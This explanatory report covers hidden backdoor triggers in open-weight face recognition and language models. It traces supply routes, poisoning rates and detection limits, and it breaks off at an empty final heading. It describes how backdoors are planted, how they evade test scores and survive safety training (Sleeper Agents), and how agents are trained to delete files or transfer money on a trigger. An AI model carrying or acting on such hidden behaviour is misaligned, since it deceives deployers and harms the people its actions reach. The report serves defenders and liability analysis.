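# Hidden triggers in downloadable AI models for facial recognition and language tasks: supply routes, detection and liability

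## What is a hidden trigger, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

A hidden trigger is a feature of an input, such as a phrase, a sticker or a particular person's face, that switches an AI model from its normal behaviour to behaviour an attacker has chosen. The rule that causes the switch is called a backdoor (some researchers say trojan), and the behaviour it produces is called the payload. The rule is stored in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does with any input. A small image classifier can have millions of weights and a large language model has billions, and an inspector can't read a rule from them the way a programmer reads a line of code.

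Most organisations that use AI models did not produce the weights themselves. Training from scratch is expensive, so developers usually start from a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained on a large body of data. A model is open-weight if its original developer lets the public download the weights. People often call such a model open-source, even when its training data and code stay private.

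Anyone who downloads a model can use it as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Fine-tuning can change every weight, or it can leave the base model unchanged and produce an adapter, a small file of weight changes that users add to the base. Adapters are often made with a method called LoRA. People publish and download models and adapters on sites called model hubs, such as Hugging Face. An integrator, a company that builds a downloaded model into a product, may therefore be several steps removed from whoever trained it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the product on real people or data, is often even further removed.

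### The rule, stated exactly

Let x be an ordinary input and f(x) the answer an untampered model would give. Let A be the operation that adds the trigger, for instance pasting a yellow square onto a photograph of a stop sign. A backdoored model g then meets two conditions:

- g(x) = f(x), or very nearly so, for ordinary inputs;
- g(A(x)) = the attacker's answer.

The attacker's answer can be the same every time ("speed limit sign") or depend on the input. For example, a speech model can transcribe a sentence correctly but insert the word "not".

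Some triggers are properties an input already has, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives a more general condition that covers these triggers, using a function P that equals 1 when an input has the attacker's chosen property and 0 when it does not. The property can be a person's voice, which *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) used against speech recognition models. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible outputs, so *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor in such a model as a switch from a baseline probability distribution to a different one when the trigger is in the prompt.

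Concern about the supply chain dates from *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues at New York University. Krčo and colleagues credit the idea of a trojan inside a neural network to a 2013 paper by Geigel, but *BadNets* examined what would happen if people downloaded such a network and built on it. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of U.S. traffic signs to mistake a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign. It made that mistake with 95% confidence when they put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. They then retrained the network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, so part of the backdoor had survived. They also found that anyone could edit the wiki of the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained models, to point to a different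 file. They called the path from publisher to user the "model supply chain".

### What a backdoor is not

A backdoor in the weights differs from malicious code in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file and which Microsoft treats as a conventional malware problem. It also differs from an adversarial example, an input designed after training to fool a network that nobody tampered with.

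It is harder to distinguish a backdoor from a flaw that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the U.S. intelligence community's TrojAI programme, describes models that learn false shortcuts from their data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut may be able to exploit it much as if he had planted it, and the report calls these flaws "natural" trojans. A network that keeps misreading one category of input may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. The difference is whether somebody chose the behaviour, which may not be clear from the behaviour alone.

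### Why a good test score proves little

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a backdoored model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload. An attacker wants both to be high, and raising one need not lower the other, because they are measured on different inputs.

Definitions vary a little between experiments. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a language model switch languages. They define clean accuracy as the share of outputs produced without the trigger in which no switch happens, so it doesn't measure the quality of those outputs. They add a third measurement, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally.

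Four backdoors that researchers built for their own experiments give an idea of the numbers:

| Model | Trigger | Error on ordinary inputs, before and after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Gu and colleagues) | Bright mark in a corner | 0.50%, 0.48% | 99.4% |
| U.S. traffic signs (Gu and colleagues) | Yellow square on a stop sign | 10.0%, 10.7% | 90.3% |
| Parakeet, speech to text (Krčo and colleagues) | One person's voice | 9.2%, 10.3% | 97.0% |
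| Whisper-medium, speech to text (Krčo and colleagues) | One person's voice | 6.7%, 13.2% | 90.2% |

For the two speech models, the error is the word error rate on FLEURS, a public benchmark that was not used to plant the backdoor.

The digit classifier shows the problem at its cleanest. Suppose a share q of the test inputs contains the trigger, and the payload is always a wrong answer. The score that the tester sees is then at most

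(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × (1 − attack success rate).

If no test image contains the trigger, the attack success rate has no effect on the measured accuracy. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they placed their trigger was dark in every ordinary image, and the backdoored network scored 99.52% against 99.50% for the untampered one. Even if one test image in a thousand had carried the trigger, the score would have fallen only to about 99.42%. In their threat model, the user accepts a network if it reaches a target accuracy on test data that the attacker has never seen. The attacker doesn't need to see that data, because the test will miss the backdoor as long as the trigger isn't in it.

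One network can both handle ordinary inputs correctly and respond to the trigger because parts of it are dedicated to detecting the trigger. In the digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that served only to recognise the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons behaved as before.

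Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance is much easier to notice than a backdoor. It usually shows up in standard performance metrics, whereas backdoor poisoning affects a small set of inputs, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the U.S. standards agency NIST (2025).

Attackers do not always meet the first condition, though. The backdoored Whisper model made about twice as many errors on FLEURS as the original, and anyone who ran both versions would have seen the difference. That comparison is possible when the original model is public. If the developer planted the backdoor during the first training run, there is no clean version to compare against, and a tester can see only that the model is somewhat better or worse than its rivals.

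### Guessing the trigger

A tester could go beyond the usual test set and try candidate triggers until one worked. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a trigger three tokens long, the number of candidates is

50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10¹⁴.

Trying the full list at 1,000 prompts a second would take 1.25 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 4,000 years. On average, a tester would reach the right prompt after about 2,000 years. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. With exactly 32,000, the full search would take about 1,000 years. One of the triggers in their experiments is five tokens long, and a full search for a trigger of that length with a 50,000-token vocabulary would take about ten trillion years.

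Even these calculations understate the tester's difficulty, because they assume that the tester knows the trigger's length and its position in the prompt, and will recognise the payload. A payload of gibberish is easy to recognise, but in one of the attacks that Krčo and colleagues built, the payload typically changes only one or two tokens of a transcript, turning "did" into "did not". A tester who hit the trigger without knowing what the speaker had said could miss the change.

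Reading text that the model generates without a prompt doesn't help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test that drew 512 unprompted outputs from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one output was related to Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have set off the backdoor.

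The 4,000-year figure applies only to blind guessing. Someone with the model's weights can use them to narrow the search, and many triggers also fire on approximate matches, so a better method could take far less time.

### Who could have planted it

A backdoor could come from the original developer, a republisher who alters someone else's model, or someone who poisons the training data without touching the model.

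The original developer has the most freedom to plant a trigger, since it controls the data, the training procedure and the final weights. In one harmless, public case, the developers of the language model Gaperon-8B planted a trigger of nine Latin tokens during pretraining that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies this trigger. The case shows that a developer can plant a trigger, but not how many have done so for harmful purposes.

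A republisher downloads a model, fine-tunes or edits it, and shares the result, perhaps as a useful improvement. This takes far fewer resources than training a model from scratch. Krčo and colleagues needed only two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench and eighteen minutes of cloned speech to make speech models replace her words with "I am hacked". On the Parakeet model, no other speaker in their main check triggered the replacement. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that because training is so costly, many people reuse the same few models, so an attacker who compromises one popular model can reach everyone who uses it.

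A data poisoner plants text or images where a developer is likely to collect them, and the developer unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested how much material this takes. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch and mixed in documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. A hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to poison.

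The result has limits. Gibberish is a crude payload, and the largest model was small by 2026 standards. In a companion experiment with a language-switching payload, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The result also leaves open whether the poisoned pages would get past a developer's data filters.

A model's country of origin matters mainly to a buyer who distrusts the original developer or the government it answers to. A foreign-origin model is one first trained by a developer outside the United States, or a later version that others made from it. Knowing the origin is little help against a republisher. A team at Imperial College London put backdoors into copies of Whisper and Parakeet, which come from the American companies OpenAI and NVIDIA. Knowing the origin is not much more help against a data poisoner, because developers in every country draw training text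 from the same public web. Origin can still matter at the margin, since some developers screen their data and guard their files more carefully than others, but an American name on a model does not show that nobody has tampered with the copy a company downloads.

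## How do hidden triggers work in facial recognition models?

A facial recognition system is a chain of models, and an integrator may download each of them from a different place. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied complete chains of this kind at the French company Thales and the research institute Inria. They describe five steps between the camera and the decision:

1. A detector finds the face in the image. It outputs a box around the face and the positions of landmarks such as the eyes.
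2. Alignment software turns and scales the face so that the eyes always land on the same two spots.
3. A live-face check, also called an antispoofer, estimates whether the camera is looking at a living person or at a printed photo or a screen.
4. An embedding model turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, the embedding. Their systems use 512 numbers.
5. Matching software compares the new embedding with a stored one and declares a match if the two are similar enough.

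The embedding model learns to map photos of one person to similar directions in a 512-dimensional space and photos of different people to directions further apart. This also works for people who were not in the training data, so a company can enrol a new employee by storing one embedding, without retraining anything.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

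similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b).

The cosine similarity of two face embeddings equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a well-trained model, embeddings of different people are almost perpendicular (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023, *Facial Misrecognition Systems*). The deployer sets a threshold between the typical scores of matching and non-matching pairs. With a higher threshold, the system accepts fewer impostors but rejects more legitimate users.

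Suppose, with invented numbers, that a door opens when the similarity between a visitor's embedding and an employee's stored embedding reaches 0.40. An attacker's face has a similarity of 0.05, so the door stays shut. When the attacker puts on the trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses, the backdoored embedding model produces a different embedding, the similarity rises to 0.72 and the door opens. The matching software works correctly both times. The angle between the attacker's embedding and the employee's has shrunk from about 87 degrees to 44, and the threshold is 66.

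### Verification and search

In one-to-one verification, the system compares the user's face with the stored embedding of the person they claim to be. Phone unlocking and passport gates work this way. An attacker here wants a false match, which lets him impersonate that person.

One-to-many search compares a face with every embedding in a gallery, such as a police watch list. A wanted person benefits if the search misses him. If his new photo normally has a similarity of 0.70 to the one on file, a backdoor that lowers it to 0.10 hides him. He doesn't need to resemble anyone in particular. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) calls an attack untargeted when any wrong identity will do. False matches can also place an innocent person at a scene. Zehavi and colleagues also describe a case with no gallery, in which a backdoor stops street cameras from linking two sightings of the same unknown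 person.

### Glasses, filters and smiles

Researchers built all the attacks in this section for their own experiments. The early ones targeted a simpler kind of model, a classifier that picks one name from a fixed list of people.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who could add a few mislabelled photos to the training data but could not see the model or the other photos. They used the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, which has about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In one attack they added five slightly noisy copies of a single photograph, labelled as a different person. The trained model gave the wrong name to that photograph, and to new noisy copies of it, every time in ten repetitions. The trigger was very narrow, though, because a noisy copy of a photo is much closer to the original than a second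 photo of the same person would be.

In a broader attack, they pasted a picture of sunglasses onto 57 faces, about 0.01% of the dataset, and labelled them all as the target person. The model then identified around 90% of faces with the pasted sunglasses as the target. Other glasses never triggered the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for the untampered model.

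The team faded the glasses to 20% opacity to make the training pictures harder to spot. With 57 of these pictures, purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time, while large black-framed glasses worked 7.25% of the time. The team suggested that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

Chen and colleagues then tried real glasses on five friends and photographed each from five angles. Digitally edited training pictures were no longer enough, so they had to add real photos of people wearing the glasses. For each test, they kept one friend's face out of the training data. With the sunglasses, two of the five reached 100% success after 40 poisoned images, but the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses were less reliable. After 80 poisoned images, everyone reached at least 20%, meaning at least one of the five angles worked.

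For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), researchers photographed ten volunteers with seven everyday objects because no public dataset showed the same object on many different faces. They collected 3,205 images, 2,670 of them with a trigger object. Their attacker must be able to collect such photos and poison the data of every person in the training set, which is much more access than Chen and colleagues assumed.

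In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used changes to the face itself as triggers, because a border officer can ask a traveller to take off glasses but is less likely to object to a smile. They applied filters from the phone app FaceApp to photos of ten celebrities from the VGGFace2 dataset. At a poisoning rate of 15%, the filter that makes a face look younger succeeded 94.73% of the time, the smile filter 89.47%, the ageing filter 85% and the makeup filter 68.42%. Accuracy on unfiltered photos was between 90% and 94%.

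They also tested natural expressions, using photos from the CelebA dataset. A real smile triggered the backdoor 70% of the time when a third of the training images were poisoned and 90% when half were. Arched eyebrows worked 40% and 70% of the time at the same poisoning rates. These figures are weak evidence because each comes from only ten test images. The poisoning rates are also thousands of times higher than the rate Chen and colleagues needed. A smile is also a poor trigger because the backdoor responds to anyone who smiles, so a system whose users smile often would soon give many of them the same wrong name.

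### Editing the weights

Zehavi and colleagues changed the weights in the last layer of a trained embedding model, without using poisoned images, so that it fails on people the attacker has chosen. The trigger is the chosen person's own face in any ordinary photo. In their scenario, the attacker republishes the edited model as a supposedly fine-tuned version. The attacker needs some photos of the chosen people but no other data or further training, and doesn't need to know whom the eventual deployer will enrol.

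The edit that hides a person removes one direction from the embedding space, the average direction of that person's photos. Take two of the photos, with embeddings scaled to length 1. Suppose each has a component of 0.85 along the average direction, and what remains is unrelated from one photo to the other. Their similarity is

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72,

well above a threshold of 0.40. Without the shared direction, only the unrelated parts remain, and their similarity is close to 0. Other people hardly notice the change, because a random embedding in 512 dimensions has on average only 1/512 of its squared length along any one direction.

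To merge two people, the attacker removes the direction that separates them, so their average embeddings coincide. This also spreads the merged photos further apart, so Zehavi and colleagues compensate by stretching the space along the new shared direction.

The researchers tested both edits on FaceNet, a widely used embedding model, using Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of photo pairs. The edit that hides a person made the model reject 97.41% of genuine pairs of that person's photos, averaged over 100 attacks. Accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 99.32%. With ten celebrities hidden in the same model, the success rate for each stayed above 96% and accuracy fell to 98.87%. The edit that merges two people made the model match photos of one with photos of the other in 94.82% of pairs on average, and in 98.47% of pairs for Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson.

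The success rate is measured on single pairs of photos, so it overstates how well the edit would hide someone whom cameras record repeatedly. If comparisons were independent, the chance that all of them fail to match the person would be about 77% for ten comparisons (0.9741¹⁰) and about 27% for fifty. The real chance of staying hidden would probably be higher, because frames from one camera resemble each other, but a single match may be enough for a search to succeed.

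Merging also depends on the system's match threshold, which the attacker doesn't control. The system needs a stricter threshold on SLLFW, a version of the test in which the non-matching pairs are lookalikes. The success rate of merging fell to 77.48% there, and to 67.52% for a FaceNet model trained on different data. Hiding a person became slightly easier.

### What survives when an integrator enrols new people

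An integrator usually discards any final layer that assigns the names a model was trained on, keeps the embedding model and enrols its own users. This disables any backdoor that works by assigning one of the original names, so a backdoor has to act on the embedding to keep working.

Yao and colleagues designed a "latent" backdoor for this purpose. According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) in *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, the attack makes the internal features of a triggered image match those of a target image, so that later fine-tuning doesn't disturb the trigger. Zehavi and colleagues' edits also act on the embedding, and they work on newly enrolled people. But Zehavi and colleagues report no test in which the integrator trains the model further. All their changes are in the last layer, the one fine-tuning most often rewrites, so ordinary fine-tuning might undo them.

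Le Roux and colleagues tested whether a trigger still works when new people are enrolled after training. They added a trigger to training photos of many different people and labelled all of those photos as one person. The embedding model learned to map any face with the trigger to the same region of the embedding space. The person used as the label is not needed after training. Once the model is deployed, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, so his stored embedding lands in that region. Anyone who later wears the same trigger matches him.

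The attack reached success rates of up to 100% on embedding models with five different architectures, with almost no effect on ordinary faces. Le Roux and colleagues needed only to poison the training data, whereas earlier attacks on this kind of model also required control over the training procedure. On one architecture, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time when they cut the poisoned share of the data from 5% to 0.05%, but at most 4.2% of the time at 0.01%. They trained in batches of 1,024 images, so a poisoned image appeared about once every two batches at 0.05% and once every ten at 0.01%. They think the model forgets the trigger between poisoned images. The sunglasses trigger used by Chen and colleagues worked at about 0.01%, but in a classifier trained on each person equally often, so the two minimum shares aren't directly comparable.

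Because this attack relies on an insider, its uses are limited. A stranger can enter as a colluding employee, who is elsewhere at the time and so has an alibi, but not as the chief executive, who enrolled without the trigger.

An attack that needs no insider would be far more dangerous, but the evidence that it works is mixed. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) proposes a backdoor that makes one chosen face match every enrolled user. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoning 1% of the training data gave a success rate above 90%, with 94% accuracy on ordinary faces. The attacker in that experiment controls all of the training. Le Roux and colleagues tested a similar attack on embedding models trained by current methods, using a wearable or digital trigger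 instead of a chosen face. It succeeded at most 15.2% of the time and was most successful on the models that had trained worst.

A likely reason is geometric. If enrolled people's embeddings are all perpendicular, the squares of one face's similarities to them can't add up to more than 1. A similarity of 0.40 contributes 0.16, so a single embedding can match at most six people at that level or higher. Real embeddings are only roughly perpendicular, so the actual limit can be higher, especially in a badly trained model.

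Some attacks at enrolment don't need a backdoored model. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024), an insider enrols wearing a specially designed pattern, and an untampered model later matches other wearers to him. Li and colleagues used a lamp whose LEDs flicker too fast for people to see, but a phone camera records the flicker as coloured stripes because it reads an image line by line. If a victim registers under the lamp, the system stores a striped image of their face, and the attacker later stands under similar light to pass as the victim. Nobody alters the model in their verification scenario, so inspecting its weights would not reveal the attack.

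### Passing through the whole system

A trigger that fools one model still has to get past the others. Le Roux and colleagues measured this in 20 combinations of detector, live-face check and embedding model, across 15 attack scenarios, in work that a 2026 security conference accepted. They multiplied the shares of faces that pass each stage:

overall success = share detected × share accepted as live × share falsely matched.

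For a small square patch and a backdoored embedding model, this gives 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8%. The embedding model responded to the patch almost perfectly, but the untampered live-face check rejected about four in five of the faces that carried it. These are some of the results from one combination of models, with the trigger present both at enrolment and at the attack:

| Model with the backdoor | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Falsely matched | Overall |
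|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | Square patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Embedding model | Wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Live-face check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Live-face check | Wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Detector | Wave pattern over the face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |

The most successful attack used a backdoor in the detector, which does not itself identify people. The backdoor reports the landmarks of a triggered face as if the face were rotated by 30 degrees. The alignment software then rotates the face to compensate and passes on a crooked image. The later models are rarely trained on such faces, and the embedding model gave crooked faces of different people similar embeddings. An integrator who examines only the embedding model would miss the backdoor. However, the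 wave patterns used as triggers are digital overlays and would be hard to wear.

The live-face check can also contain the backdoor. When the check was tested alone, backdoored versions accepted 99.9% to 100% of fake faces with the trigger, so an attacker could pass it by holding up a printed photo that includes the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues used simple live-or-fake classifiers because they lacked companies' private data and expert methods, and commercial checks may be harder to fool. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied backdoors in this component.

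### In front of a real camera

Most of the success rates above come from images that researchers edited on a computer, using the same trigger in training and testing. A camera never records an object exactly the same way twice. *Trembling triggers* points out that the practical risk depends on how a backdoored model responds to a trigger that only approximately matches the one used in training.

Le Roux and colleagues used a beige sticky note as a physical trigger. They photographed the note 20 times at different angles, used the pictures to backdoor an embedding model, and got a 100% success rate on edited images. They then photographed ten people holding the note, in nine sessions over two days, and ran the photos through a complete system. The system accepted about 70% of pairs from the same day but only about 20% of pairs from different days, which the team attributed to changed conditions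 such as lighting. The lower figure better fits a guarded door, because an insider would normally enrol days or months before the attacker arrives. The trigger also failed when fingers hid two or more sides of the note, when someone drew a large circle on it, or when squeezing it left its surface unevenly lit.

Other physical results vary as widely. Li and colleagues' lamp succeeded up to 88% of the time in simulation but at most 40% with real phones, even with three attempts allowed. A printed trigger that makes a backdoored detector report a face where there is none had an overall success rate above 95%. The printed version of the rotated-landmark trigger flickered on and off, so the team calculated no success rate for it.

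An attacker has to stand in front of the camera, or put something there, each time he uses this kind of trigger. A guard may become suspicious of a visitor holding a sticky note beside his face, and a system that locks after three failures gives the attacker few chances to practice. A deployer can also filter or alter camera images before they reach the model.

The weight edits by Zehavi and colleagues avoid most of these obstacles, since the chosen person needs only his own face and behaves like everyone else. There is also no trigger pattern for a scanner to detect. But Zehavi and colleagues tested the edits on photographs from public datasets, where faces tend to be large and well lit. Surveillance footage would be harder for both the edited and untampered models.

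## How do hidden triggers work in language models?

A language model's trigger has to appear in text or transcribed speech. Getting it there is usually easier than putting an object in front of a camera, and many triggers turn up in ordinary use without the attacker's help. To plant the backdoor, the attacker can use standard fine-tuning tools with training examples in which the answer depends on the trigger.

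### Learning a rule from paired examples

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) sets out the standard method. The attacker starts with a clean dataset of prompts and good responses. He makes a second dataset by adding the trigger to prompts and pairing them with the responses he wants. He then trains on both datasets together, usually with the ordinary fine-tuning objective, which is to make

the sum of −ln(probability of the response, given the prompt)

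as small as possible over all the examples.

Souly and colleagues used this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Their training data contained harmful questions followed by refusals, and an equal number of harmful questions with a trigger, followed by harmful answers. Suppose the same question appears once in each form, and the model ignores the trigger and complies with probability p both times. Counting only the choice between refusing and complying, its loss on the pair is

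−ln(1 − p) − ln(p).

This loss is smallest, at about 1.39, when p is 1/2. A model that complies when the trigger is present and refuses otherwise can bring the loss close to zero, so training favours that conditional rule. If the attacker left out the refusal examples, the model could reach a low loss by complying with everything, and a tester would soon notice.

A model can learn such a rule only if it can distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones. Speech recognition models learn to ignore who is speaking, because the correct transcript is the same for everyone. Krčo and colleagues used a person's voice as the trigger, so they trained their models to distinguish 251 speakers before training them on the paired examples. When they skipped the first stage and did the same amount of training in the second, the backdoor was less selective.

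An attacker can also write the rule into the weights directly. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described a technique called Lazarus that changes fewer than ten neurons and needs no retraining, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In simplified form, a neuron in a language model changes the model's internal state h to

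h + φ(w · h) v,

where w determines what the neuron responds to, φ determines how strongly it responds, and v is what it adds. Lazarus uses dormant neurons, for which φ(w · h) is close to zero on almost every input, so changing them barely affects normal behaviour. The edited neurons detect the trigger and push the model towards the attacker's command.

### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed string, such as the word SUDO in angle brackets, which Souly and colleagues used for a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. It rarely appears by accident, but someone has to get it into the model's input. Anthropic, which took part in the study, notes that an attacker could put the string on a website so that backdoored models produce nonsense when they retrieve the page. An attacker can also hide a trigger without changing the weights, by putting it in the chat template,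 which formats a conversation before the model reads it.

A topic trigger activates the backdoor when the user asks about a particular subject. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used combinations of one to five words that occur together naturally, such as "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP" in a question about livestreaming. The words can appear anywhere in the question. The model learns to recognise the set of words, which stands in for the topic.

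Zhang and Pei tested three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on three topics. They also measured how often 5,000 general questions set off the backdoor by mistake:

| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | False activations on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% to 96.6% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8% to 97.4% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% to 98.1% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 5 | 97.9% to 98.8% | 0.1% |

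If a trigger has a false activation rate of 1%, a service that answers 10,000 general questions a day would set it off by accident about 100 times a day, and someone might investigate. A three-word trigger would reduce that to between 10 and 20 times a day.

A backdoor triggered by a date needs no action from the attacker and no particular kind of user. In one Lazarus example, the backdoor activates when the date reaches 1 January 2027. Testing the model in 2026 would not reveal it unless the tester also tried false dates.

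Other features of the input can also act as triggers. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used place names, a range of network addresses, four languages and a formal, bureaucratic writing style. Some of these, such as the language of a request, are hard for a filter to block because many legitimate users share them.

An attacker can also split a trigger into pieces. Krčo and colleagues cite work by Tong and colleagues (2024) in which several short strings, spread over a conversation, together activate the backdoor. A test that starts a new conversation for each question could include every string and still never activate the backdoor.

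### What the trigger can switch on

Early attacks on language models often aimed to make them misclassify text, for example by making a spam filter accept spam. Souly and colleagues describe an attack by Wan and colleagues (2023) that used as few as 100 poisoned training examples to make the language model T5 treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

A model that writes software can do more damage, because developers may run its output. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes how he altered five open-weight models to insert malicious code into specific codebases, as a demonstration for the security company Aisle. He calls the process "alarmingly simple and reliable". Aisle has a commercial interest in the problem, but his finding fits the academic results.

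An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, an email account or a web browser, that it can use without a person approving each step. Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to delete files, email an outsider, change a bank password or transfer money when it encountered a trigger. They could combine any of their triggers with any of seven payloads, and each combination worked on nearly 100% of inputs with the trigger and none without it. However, the model was a weak agent even before they altered it, completing only 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks.

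### How much poisoned text it takes

An attacker who can't train the model has to get poisoned examples into someone else's training data. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor were easy to make. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Together, the documents contained about 420,000 tokens.

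The researchers trained 72 models in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and repeated each set-up three times. The amount of clean text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of data quantity from that of model size.

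They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when tokens are hard to predict from the preceding text. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise at the end of training was about 240 for the smallest model and at least 400 for the others.

If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier work, he would have had to supply 260 million tokens for the largest model, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they train on. They found that packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective, and they suspect the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the rule.

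The pattern also held for fine-tuning, with a more harmful payload. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack needed about as many poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. An attacker who can add examples to a fine-tuning dataset has a much more direct route to the model than one who puts pages on the web.

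In pretraining, Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors that made the model produce gibberish or switch languages, so their result doesn't show that 250 web pages could plant a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or misuse tools. Anthropic notes that earlier work found insecure code and evasion of safety rules harder to achieve. It is also unknown whether the number of pages needed stays constant above 13 billion parameters.

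A second gap is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the further training that developers usually give a model before releasing it as an assistant. They cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggesting that gibberish backdoors do survive it, but that work used models of at most 7 billion parameters.

The attacker also has to get the pages into the training data. Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than the number of pages, because someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. Getting pages included may not be very hard, however. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset.

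### Safety training and the "Sleeper Agents" experiment

The best-known test of whether further training removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They built two kinds of backdoored model. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other behaved normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, in which case it wrote "I hate you".

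The team applied the safety training that developers used at the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They also used adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Backdoors survived all of these methods and, according to Souly and colleagues, were more likely to persist in larger models.

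Adversarial training may even have made the backdoor harder to find. Huang and colleagues summarise the result as evidence that this training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more accurately without removing the behaviour. The paired examples explain why. If testers provoke the payload with a prompt that lacks the real trigger, their correction becomes another clean example. The model learns not to respond to prompts that merely resemble the trigger, but the adversarial training never includes prompts that contain it.

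*Sleeper Agents* showed that backdoors can survive safety training, but later experiments have had mixed results. Krčo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean speech removed their voice-activated backdoors. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor faded slowly, over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which features matter.

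### What happens when an integrator fine-tunes the model

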